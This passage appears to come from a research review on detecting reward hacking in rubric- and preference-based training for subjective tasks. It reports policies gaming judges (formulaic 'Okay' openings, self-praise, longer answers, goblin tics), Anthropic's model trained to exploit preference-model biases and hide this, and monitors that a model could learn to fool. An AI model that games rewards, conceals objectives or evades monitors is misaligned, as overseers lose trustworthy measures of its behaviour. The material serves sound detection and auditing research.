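Besides the short-story run, Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model. Its preference model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. For an outside check, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which the counselling model talks with 50 simulated patients for ten turns each. An LLM judge scores each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

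| Judge | Without penalties: best checkpoint | Without penalties: step 200 | With penalties: best checkpoint | With penalties: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.13 | 4.06 |

The preference score kept rising in the run without penalties while all three judges' scores fell. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek did not help write the penalties, so GLM 5.2's preferences can't explain the whole difference. But GLM 5.2 played the patients in every conversation, and its scores also fell slightly in the run with penalties.

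The two policies differed most in how natural their replies sounded. Averaged over the late checkpoints, GLM 5.2 gave the policy trained with penalties 3.66 for naturalness and the one trained without them 2.52. Replies lose points on this criterion for repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which is close to what many of the penalties forbid. Without this criterion, the overall gain falls from 0.45 to 0.29, so the penalties seem to have improved more than style, but by less than the overall score suggests.

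When the policy was trained without penalties, the share of its replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In one conversation, a patient under stress wrote that all they could do was pray. This policy's reply began "Okay, I hear you", praised prayer, listed the patient's worries and offered a choice between changing the subject and carrying on. The policy trained with penalties acknowledged the prayer in a sentence and asked what the patient was praying for.

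By the end of training, GLM 5.2 had written 20 penalties for counselling. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained without these penalties triggered at least one, and its replies triggered more than four on average. Replies from the policy trained with them averaged fewer than two.

The average penalty count nearly tripled during training without penalties, so replies already triggered roughly one and a half penalties each at the start. The increase is decent evidence of gaming. The 90% figure is weaker evidence, because 20 broad descriptions would probably also catch many replies from a good human counsellor, and the paper gives no human comparison.

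The count also includes some habits more than once. Five of the 20 penalties are for overexplaining why a symptom matters or an exercise works. Dynalize has a separate check for duplicates, but it apparently did not remove them.

### Repairing the preference model

Baldo and colleagues tried to use new training data to stop a preference model from rewarding bad habits. They built about 15,000 new pairs from replies generated during training, added them to the original data, and trained a new preference model. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty.

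The new preference model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a policy was trained against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the preference score climbed. This may be partly because the team required preferred replies to score well with the old preference model, so the new one could inherit any bias that the penalties didn't cover.

In this setting GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties. Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the first set, but at least six closely match old ones, including those for asking several questions at once, offering a menu of answers and restating what the patient has just said. Others are new, including one for replies such as "Night." that end a conversation without any warmth, which is nearly the opposite of the old problem. The new pairs may have taught the preference model that short replies are safe.

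The team also let the policy write up to four replies in the same conversation. The preference model then had the earlier replies as context and might have scored a fourth "Okay" lower. MindEval scores still fell, and several of the same habits returned.

### Fixed lists and growing rubrics

Writing the anti-gaming criteria once takes less work. Yang and colleagues' RIFL method adds a fixed set of penalties for known failures to every rubric. This can work for tricks that look the same across prompts, but many don't. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite earlier work on a policy that learned to praise itself with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant". They argue that general criteria are poor at catching such lines when the wording depends on the prompt.

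Their example of a gap in a rubric comes from a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant.

To close such gaps, a language model (o3-mini) compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It writes a new criterion for any difference the rubric doesn't cover, and the program adds these criteria to the rubric before scoring the answers. Comparing eight pairs per prompt adds about eight criteria to each rubric. The model's instructions are to write criteria that separate helpful answers from "those gaming the system".

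Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. If a true rubric exists and the current one covers only part of it, then

error in the training direction ≤ k × total weight of the missing criteria

where k depends on the policy. Suppose the missing criteria have a total weight of 30. Adding some with a weight of 10 lowers the limit by a third. But the result assumes that the judge marks every criterion correctly and that each new criterion belongs in the true rubric. It gives no protection against a bad criterion, and for a short story the existence of a true rubric is itself in doubt.

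They tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |
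| Same, plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |

Policies trained with the growing rubrics scored about 10 points higher than the policy trained with the fixed list, but only 0.1 or 1.2 points higher once the benchmark adjusts for length. The gain over the untrained model shrinks similarly, from 25 points to about 2. So these policies probably learned to write longer answers, one of the best-known ways to game a judge, even though some of the new criteria warned against listing too much. The policies trained with the growing rubrics did better on Arena-Hard, winning 56.5% and 55.7% of comparisons, while the fixed-list policy won 53.8%.

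None of these figures measures gaming directly, but a developer can read the criteria added to a growing rubric to see what the policy has started doing. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, for a model that searches the web and writes answers with citations.

### Withholding criteria from the reward

Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, leaves the wording of the rubric alone. At each training step the program ignores a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

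reward = weight of kept criteria that are met / weight of all kept criteria

All the answers to a prompt face the same kept criteria. Otherwise GRPO would be comparing answers marked against different lists.

The idea is that a policy can't rely on a shortcut that earns reward only some of the time. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion worth 4, and the second from four criteria worth 1 each. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both leads average 2, but the first is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the shortcut's advantage less reliable without reducing its average relative to the broader answer's, which may slow the policy in learning the shortcut. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established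 mechanism.

They tested it in the medical and science runs where a reference judge's scores had peaked and then fallen. The table shows the reference judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medicine: full rubric | Medicine: about half dropped | Science: full rubric | Science: about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
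| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was 7 points, in science. Dropout hardly changed the best scores, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. The large science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In the medical run, dropping about 60% of the criteria left the score slightly lower than with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

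Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, and the one repeat showed no gain. The 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 26.2 with half the criteria dropped, which is the 3-point gain in the table, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The science result for the largest model is more convincing because the gain is larger and persisted when the team trained for longer.

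Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in young children, has three criteria on how rare the injury becomes after about age five. Dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together, so this requirement disappears half the time. Block Dropout improved the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8 depends on the poor second run just mentioned.

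Rubric Dropout reduces gaming but doesn't detect it. The training judge's scores on the full rubric were almost the same with and without it (97.6 and 98.0 for the largest medical model), so a developer could not have told from the training log which policy was better. Every criterion also returns to the reward eventually. To detect gaming, a developer could instead withhold some criteria permanently and check whether the policy's scores on them stop rising while its scores on the others continue to rise. The same lenient judge would mark both sets, so this check could reveal neglected content more easily than mistaken credit.

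### A critic that looks for faults

A rubric spreads its points over many criteria, so one serious fault may cost little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, count an answer as correct only if it satisfies every criterion. That is the same as scoring it by its worst one:

score = the lowest mark on any criterion, where each mark is 0 or 1

A biography with 18 true statements and 2 false ones would score 0.9 if its statements' scores were averaged, but 0 under this rule. Checking all 20 statements takes a lot of work, so a critic picks the one it predicts is most likely to be false. An outside validator then checks that statement against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the statement is false, the policy gets 1 if it is true, and the other gets 0. Choosing at random would find an error in this biography only 10% of the time, so a critic can get more reward by learning where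 the policy tends to make errors.

The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with nearly six times as many checks.

Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic, so that only the policy kept learning, and replacing the validator's decisions with random ones. These results are for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B:

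| | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic and policy both learn | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The frozen critic led to the highest share of correct facts, partly because the policy wrote fewer facts overall. A developer who looked only at the last column would have picked the wrong method. A frozen critic gets worse as the policy adapts to it, much like any other fixed judge. In a programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%.

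The bigger problem for subjective work is that the method needs reliable decisions about which faults are real. With a random validator, training did slightly worse than no training. A validator can make such decisions for biographies and code, but mostly not for stories. If a critic objected that a twist comes from nowhere, another language model would have to rule on the objection, and the policy could learn to satisfy that model instead. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to story writing but haven't tested it there.

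Human choices can partly replace a validator. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) alternate between training a rubric writer and a judge, rewarding both when the judge picks the answer marked as preferred in a fixed set of pairs. Their system averaged 74.8% accuracy on tests of judges, compared with 70.1% for an earlier rubric-based system. But the rubric writer isn't rewarded for finding faults in a policy's latest answers, and a judge's accuracy on fixed answers has been a poor guide to whether a policy can fool it.

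### Edits that test the judge

Stress tests check the judge directly by editing answers and comparing the scores before and after. The score should stay the same if an edit doesn't affect the answer's quality and fall if it makes the answer worse. Stiennon and colleagues ran such a test by adding "What should I do?" to summaries that didn't need it.

Recent tools automate the process. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) changes an answer's layout, paraphrases it, and makes longer and shorter versions with the same facts. It also makes edits that should reverse the judge's decision. *MAWILE* (2026) describes an audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge on 250 items from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that includes writing, maths and code tasks. A planning model proposed nine kinds of edit that should leave the score unchanged, such as reordering the rubric, and five that should lower it. Kimi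 K3 then wrote the edited versions. The tool checks that each edit did what it was meant to do, and has the judge score the originals repeatedly to measure how much its scores vary without edits.

Here is a made-up audit of one story, in which repeated scores for the original vary by about 0.1:

| Edit | Score should | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.8 |
| New paragraph breaks | Stay the same | 6.8 |
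| Closing line that praises the story | Not rise | 7.4 |
| Scene that explains the ending removed | Fall | 6.8 |

The judge scores a story too highly when it contains self-praise and doesn't lower the score when the scene is missing. Testing a judge requires both kinds of edit, because a judge that gave every story a 7 would pass every test in which the score should stay the same.

Edits can also reveal that a judge penalizes a flaw under the wrong criterion. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) weakened the soundness of scientific papers and had language models review them. The soundness score didn't change significantly, but the presentation score fell. A policy trained on such reviews might learn to polish its prose instead of repairing its argument. Worse presentation didn't lower the scores for soundness or contribution.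 The reviewers were older models, and newer ones may do better.

A failed stress test proves that a judge has a weakness, but not that any policy has exploited it. To show exploitation, a developer also has to count how often the feature appears in the policy's outputs before and after training. Suppose the praising line adds 0.6 points on average, and the share of stories with such a line grows from 5% to 80%. Then about 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45 points, of the policy's higher score comes from that line. This directly estimates part of the bias in the judge's score, assuming the line adds about as much in the policy's stories as in the edited ones.

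Dynalize's penalties could provide the features to test. GLM 5.2 flags habits that appear in a few high-scoring replies, which doesn't establish that the preference model rewards them. Adding "Okay" to some replies and deleting it from others, for example, would show whether the score depends on it. If it doesn't, the habit may have spread for another reason, such as always appearing alongside something the preference model does reward.

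These tests are harder to interpret for stories and poems. Paraphrasing may make a poem worse, even though it would preserve the information in a weather report, so a judge could be right to lower the poem's score. The safest edits for creative work are those that almost any reader would call useless, such as adding a line of self-praise, or harmful, such as removing a scene.

### What these methods miss

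Criteria written from a policy's answers can catch a trick only after it has appeared, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. In their run with penalties, more and more answers began with "Okay", just as in the run without penalties, until an explicit penalty for that opening took effect.

Dynalize may take longer to detect rare tricks. Williams and colleagues trained policies that behaved badly towards only 2% of users. If Dynalize sampled 16 prompts from such a population, it would have about a 4% chance of drawing at least two from those users, the minimum for a new penalty. Over the 40 samples in a 200-step run, it would have about an 80% chance of doing so at least once. GLM 5.2 would then have to detect the problem from a few replies.

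Omissions are even harder to catch. All 20 counselling penalties describe something a reply does, such as lecturing or hedging, rather than something it fails to do, such as following up a hint that the patient is in danger. That may be because a model searching for tricks detects what is there, or because the replies had no such omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ordinary rubrics, which gave most of the weight to things an answer should contain.

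A model that writes criteria may also share the judge's blind spots. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge kept approving needless refusals even when its instructions targeted them. A model with the same weakness would be unlikely to write a criterion that penalizes them. GLM 5.2 had an advantage because it compared high-scoring and low-scoring answers instead of grading them one by one, but it still can't report a fault if it rates that fault as a strength.

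The rubric can also penalise strengths. One counselling penalty applies to replies that preface an observation with a phrase like "tell me if this misses the mark". Some psychologists would call that good practice, because it lets the patient correct the counsellor. Another penalty applies to stories built as allegories of a single emotional lesson, which some readers enjoy. Baldo and colleagues don't report asking psychologists or editors whether the listed habits are faults.

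Finally, adding a criterion to the reward gives the policy an incentive to work around it. The penalty on conversational openings names "Nice.", "Okay, so" and "Sounds good" as examples, and one sample reply from the end of the run with penalties opens with "Got it." A single reply doesn't establish a pattern, but a developer who searched only for "Okay" would conclude that the problem was gone.

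A criterion is therefore most useful for detecting gaming while it stays out of the reward. The policy trained without penalties was not trained against the 20 descriptions, so its rising count is evidence that its replies were becoming more formulaic. The other policy's lower count is weaker evidence of improvement, because that policy was trained partly to avoid those descriptions.

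## Can gaming be found without judging quality?

Counting how many replies open with "Okay" doesn't require judging whether the replies are good. Other methods also avoid that judgment by looking for traces that training against a flawed score leaves in a model's vocabulary, word probabilities or internal activity. People can agree about these traces even when they disagree about quality. But a trace only shows that the model has changed, and the change may be harmless.

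### Counting goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar after its release in November 2025, and the company began checking ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

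GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and with the Nerdy personality the model had instructions to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a non-Nerdy one.

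The instructions explain part of this, since a playful mentor might well mention a goblin. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

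This comparison controls for the task but not for the rest of the answer. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again would show how much the word itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, so its evidence about which reward was responsible is stronger than its evidence about which feature of the answers raised the score.

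A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy personality, although the training program applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The company blames a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which makes the tic more common still. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

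In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress them in that model.

Quality scores had missed all this. OpenAI points out that other faults show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric, but this one appeared gradually. Each quality score applies to a single answer, and one goblin can be harmless or even charming. The fault, as with the "galactic" stories, was how often they appeared across all the answers. In the Nerdy setting, the score meant to measure quality also rewarded mentions of the creatures.

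A count can't show whether the habit was gaming. The first goblin may have been an improvement for someone who had chosen a playful mentor, but for everyone else it was a by-product of a reward the model had received in another setting.

Someone also had to suspect the word "goblin" before anyone counted it. A developer could instead compare the frequency of every word before and after training, but testing 50,000 words at the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20 would flag about 2,500 by chance. Many of the real changes would be harmless changes in style. A person would still have to read the flagged words in context, because a word can become more frequent for good reasons, and most of the model's uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

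### When does gaming start?

OpenAI has no independent record of when the goblins began, so nobody can work out how soon a good detector should have found them. The CHERRL experiments do have such a record, because Wang and colleagues planted the bias themselves by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. They date the start of gaming like this:

1. At each training step, they subtract the clean score from the score with the bonus and average the result over all the answers. Because the bonus is 0.5, an average gap of 0.1 means that 20% of the answers are earning it.
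2. They take the answers with almost perfect scores and use fixed text patterns to measure what share of them contain the feature.
3. They smooth both measures over five neighbouring steps.
4. Gaming starts at the first step where both measures reach their thresholds.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the team tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. The most common result is the reference start, and the earliest and latest results give a range. This definition identifies when a trick spreads, whether or not the answers get worse, so the start may come well before any visible harm.

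People can apply this kind of standard consistently. Five of the researchers independently labelled the planted feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90, while the psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies reached 0.21 at best. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, who had practised and knew exactly which feature to look for. But it is still easier to judge whether an answer praises itself than whether it is good.

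#### Why some biases appeared early

The planted biases took very different times to emerge. Wang and colleagues explain this with an odds ratio, which they calculated from the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature / odds that a poor answer has it

Suppose 4% of good answers and 7% of poor ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 0.04/0.96 for good answers and 0.07/0.93 for poor ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.55. A ratio above 1 would mean self-praise was more common in good answers.

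| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Reference start (range) | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instruction-following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instruction-following | Set format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
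| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

Within each task, gaming started later when the ratio was lower. If a feature often accompanies good answers, ordinary training reinforces both, and the policy soon writes plenty of answers that earn the bonus. If the feature mostly accompanies poor answers, training works against it, and the policy takes longer to learn that it earns the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the team changed the size of the bonus. This makes gaming harder to spot by eye, because the biases that a policy exploits first are the ones that look most like good work.

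The set format spread slowly for another reason. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and every other feature at least 95% of the time. In training, the share of answers with the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%. Because the change was so gradual, a single starting step doesn't mean much, and the range for this run is wide.

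The table leaves out the two runs in which, as described earlier, the policy apparently never discovered the bonus.

#### Finding the start from training logs

A developer never sees the clean score, so Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that doesn't see it either. The agent gets the training log, with each step's prompts, rubrics, answers and final scores, but no hint about what the team had planted. It compares early answers with late ones and hypothesizes what the policy has learned to exploit. Then it writes code to measure how common the suspected trick is at different steps, and narrows the search until it can identify where the trick started.

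The best version of the agent, which used Qwen3.5-plus, was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The slow-moving format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though its estimate was still within the reference range. Analysing a run cost about five cents. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps on the same logs, depending on the model it used. It was off by 198 with the same Qwen model, so the detection agent's lower error seems to come partly from its search procedure.

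The team also tried simple monitors that read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitors raised no alarm in three of the six runs, all three of them medical. Showing them the scores as well didn't help. They judged each step separately, so they had trouble noticing patterns that only become clear when many answers are compared.

An agent can date the start of gaming accurately but misidentify its cause. In the medical run that rewarded self-praise, another version of the agent dated the start to within one step but attributed it to a formatting template. In the run that rewarded blessing phrases, it dated the start 15 steps late and attributed it to longer answers. A developer who trusted those explanations would have repaired the wrong part of the judge. The agents did better with the planted words, and in one run both versions correctly identified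 "empower" and related phrases.

These results probably overstate how well such an agent would work on an ordinary training run. The evaluation covered only the six runs in which gaming occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would falsely flag a run without gaming. The agent also worked from complete logs after training had finished, so it could compare early answers with late ones full of the trick, which wouldn't be available to an agent trying to catch gaming early.

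Each run also had only one planted bias, with an all-or-nothing bonus. A natural judge has many smaller biases, and a policy may exploit several at once while also getting better at the task. Some of this exploitation may grow from the first step, which would leave no period without gaming for comparison. Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work.

### With and without the rubric in view

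Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning measure that uses no judge at all. Their exploitation rate requires three expensive reference judges at every checkpoint, but this measure, which they call the self-internalization gap, needs only the policy and its rubrics. The idea is that a policy that has absorbed what a rubric asks for should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric. The calculation works like this:

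1. The researchers put the rubric for each of 300 test prompts into the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers.
2. They calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token.
3. They take the rubric away and calculate how probable the same policy finds the same answer.
4. They subtract and average over all the answers:

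gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.3, and since e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74, a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it, the gap moves towards zero.

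Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the gap through the two medical and two science runs described earlier. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the reference judges' score was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that climb and then level off will be strongly correlated.

The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the reference judges' score peaked. The training judge's score always peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so it couldn't show when to stop. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, the gap stopped closing and the reference score stopped rising partway through training. With GPT-OSS-120B, both kept improving to the end. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing, without running a reference judge. A margin of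 100 steps is fairly wide, though, when quality can peak as early as it did in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini.

A weak training judge may explain why the gap between answers written with and without the rubric stops shrinking. A policy that can see a two-part criterion will probably meet both parts. But if the judge gives full credit for one part, training doesn't reward the policy for including the other when it can't see the rubric, so some gap remains. This is only a guess, but the team did rule out two other explanations, that answers written with the rubric got worse during training and that changes in length accounted for the result.

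The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. This is a serious limitation, because a policy can learn a bad rubric as thoroughly as a good one. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric usually preferred the untrained model. The gap also can't be calculated in this form for a preference model, which has no written criteria to show the policy.

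### An auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's unwanted behavior without that knowledge. It trained a model to exploit biases in preference models and to conceal this, then had four teams of researchers investigate. Kocher, West and colleagues note in *Diff Mining* (2026) that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of researchers' time.

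The model had learned of 52 invented biases in preference models, some of which concern subjective work. For example, preference models supposedly rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and prefer a poem when the assistant adds extra rhyming after it.

Four teams are too few to show which kinds of access help most, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which try to make a network's internal activity readable. It uncovered the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding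 the objective.

These rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent. The agent's main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses, which pooling helped correct. Human auditors can make the same mistake, especially when a model has dozens of odd habits and any one might seem to be the whole explanation.

#### Asking for a confession

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, so that others could study it. They first trained it on documents describing the biases, then on pairs of answers that did and didn't exploit them. Finally, they trained it not to confess, after which an AI questioner almost never got it to admit what it was doing, even when the questioner already knew.

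The habits were still visible. In one conversation that Sheshadri and colleagues print, an answer about photosynthesis restates a percentage as odds and then recommends documentaries. An auditor would have learned nothing by asking the model about its motives, but might have noticed the documentary recommendations by comparing a few hundred of its answers with those of the original Llama.

#### Finding the words to count

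The method that Kocher and colleagues propose could help such an auditor decide what to look for, and it would also have spared OpenAI from having to suspect goblins. It compares a model before and after training, without having either version write an answer:

1. Both versions read the same ordinary web text, usually the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents.
2. At each position, each version gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.
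3. The program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most between the two versions.
4. It then counts how often each token appears across all 30,000 lists.

A model trained on cake recipes, for example, may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of a news article. The change is usually too small to affect what the model writes there, but it adds up over thousands of positions.

On the rebuilt Llama model, the most frequent tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements, which fit a bias towards quoting atomic numbers. Kocher and colleagues link the frequent tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. The ranking depends on the text the models read. When they read Spanish, names of colours ranked higher, which matches a bias about colour words in Spanish answers.

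The team had the list of biases when they made these matches, and some are loose. They match "math" to a habit of reassuring people that maths can be difficult, which would be hard to guess from the word. With 52 biases to choose from, a few tokens would match one by chance. An auditor without that list would have only the tokens and would still have to discover how the model's behaviour relates to them, though "chocolate" would be a useful lead.

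This model had also read thousands of words about chocolate and preference models during training. A policy that learns a trick from a judge's scores never reads a description of the trick, so its vocabulary may shift less clearly. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, gives some support for this. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

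*AuditBench* also weakens the case for special access. Its AI investigator did best with tools that need only the model's replies, especially those that use helper models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the investigator. The success of replies-only tools may not conflict with the results from the Llama model, because the replies-only methods that failed there tried to get a confession. Varied prompts give a model more chances to show its habits, even if it won't admit to them.

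### Detection from internal activity

As a model reads and writes, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into many features, each of which ideally has one meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 most active features in their Llama model and found one that responded when the model exploited a bias. It was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote.

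These habits share no vocabulary, so a word count would have treated them as unrelated. The feature suggests that the model had linked them internally. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology in general, and the researchers already knew about the biases when they interpreted it. They are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know about them.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* turns activations into readable sentences. The company tested the method on the original auditing game, whose target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate into every recipe and asked for tips. AI investigators given these sentences did better than those given other tools, and some succeeded without access to the training data. That could matter a lot to outside auditors, who rarely get such access.

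Other researchers want to recognise gaming as it happens. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* describes a monitor for Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers built it from 103 attempts at programming tasks whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, which it did in 42 attempts. They averaged the model's activations separately for passages where it was planning to cheat and passages where it declined to, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The monitor scores each token by how far the model's activations point in that direction. The scores became especially volatile shortly before the model cheated, so the researchers suggest watching for brief spikes as well as a high average.

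Programming has correct answers, but part of this result extends to other tasks. Pushing the model's activations away from cheating, using directions learned from code, also reduced gaming on natural-language tasks whose prompts state an exploitable metric, such as word count. The two kinds of gaming therefore seem to share something inside the model. However, suppressing gaming in those tasks with these directions isn't quite the same as detecting it.

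Such a monitor is much less certain to work for a short story. When a model rewrites a faulty test, it often discusses the workaround openly in its reasoning, and its activations may reflect that. But a model that has learned to put a galactic empire in every story may represent the empire as good writing, in which case the monitor may have nothing similar to detect.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this problem by reading the preference model's activations instead of the policy's. The premise is that a good answer and an exploitative one can earn the same high score, but the preference model may compute that score differently for each. One network learns to produce exploitative answers while another, the auditor, learns to tell them from genuine ones. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*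 (2026) instead applies sparse autoencoders to the policy's activations to estimate whether an answer involves gaming while the policy is still writing it.

Training a model against any of these monitors would be risky. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* warns that a capable model can learn to disguise its activations this way, so the researchers used their monitor only after training.

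The detectors also have to learn what gaming looks like from labelled examples. For code, a labeller can check whether the model tampered with a test. For stories or advice, the labeller has to decide which high-scoring answers are genuine and which are exploitative, and that is hard to do without judging their quality.

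## When can held-out human judgment settle the matter?

When people are the final judges of quality, a developer can ask people whether training improved the answers. Human judgment is held out when it comes from people who contributed no labels, ratings or rubrics to the training score. The policy can't have adapted to those individuals, but it may have adapted to habits they share with the people who supplied the labels.

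A basic check works like this:

1. The developer collects prompts that the policy has never trained on.
2. An early checkpoint, usually the model before this stage of training, and a late one both answer every prompt.
3. Readers see the two answers in random order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which, and pick the better one.
4. The developer compares the late checkpoint's share of the choices with the rise in the training score.

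Human comparisons much like these exposed the decline in the 2020 summarisation experiment.

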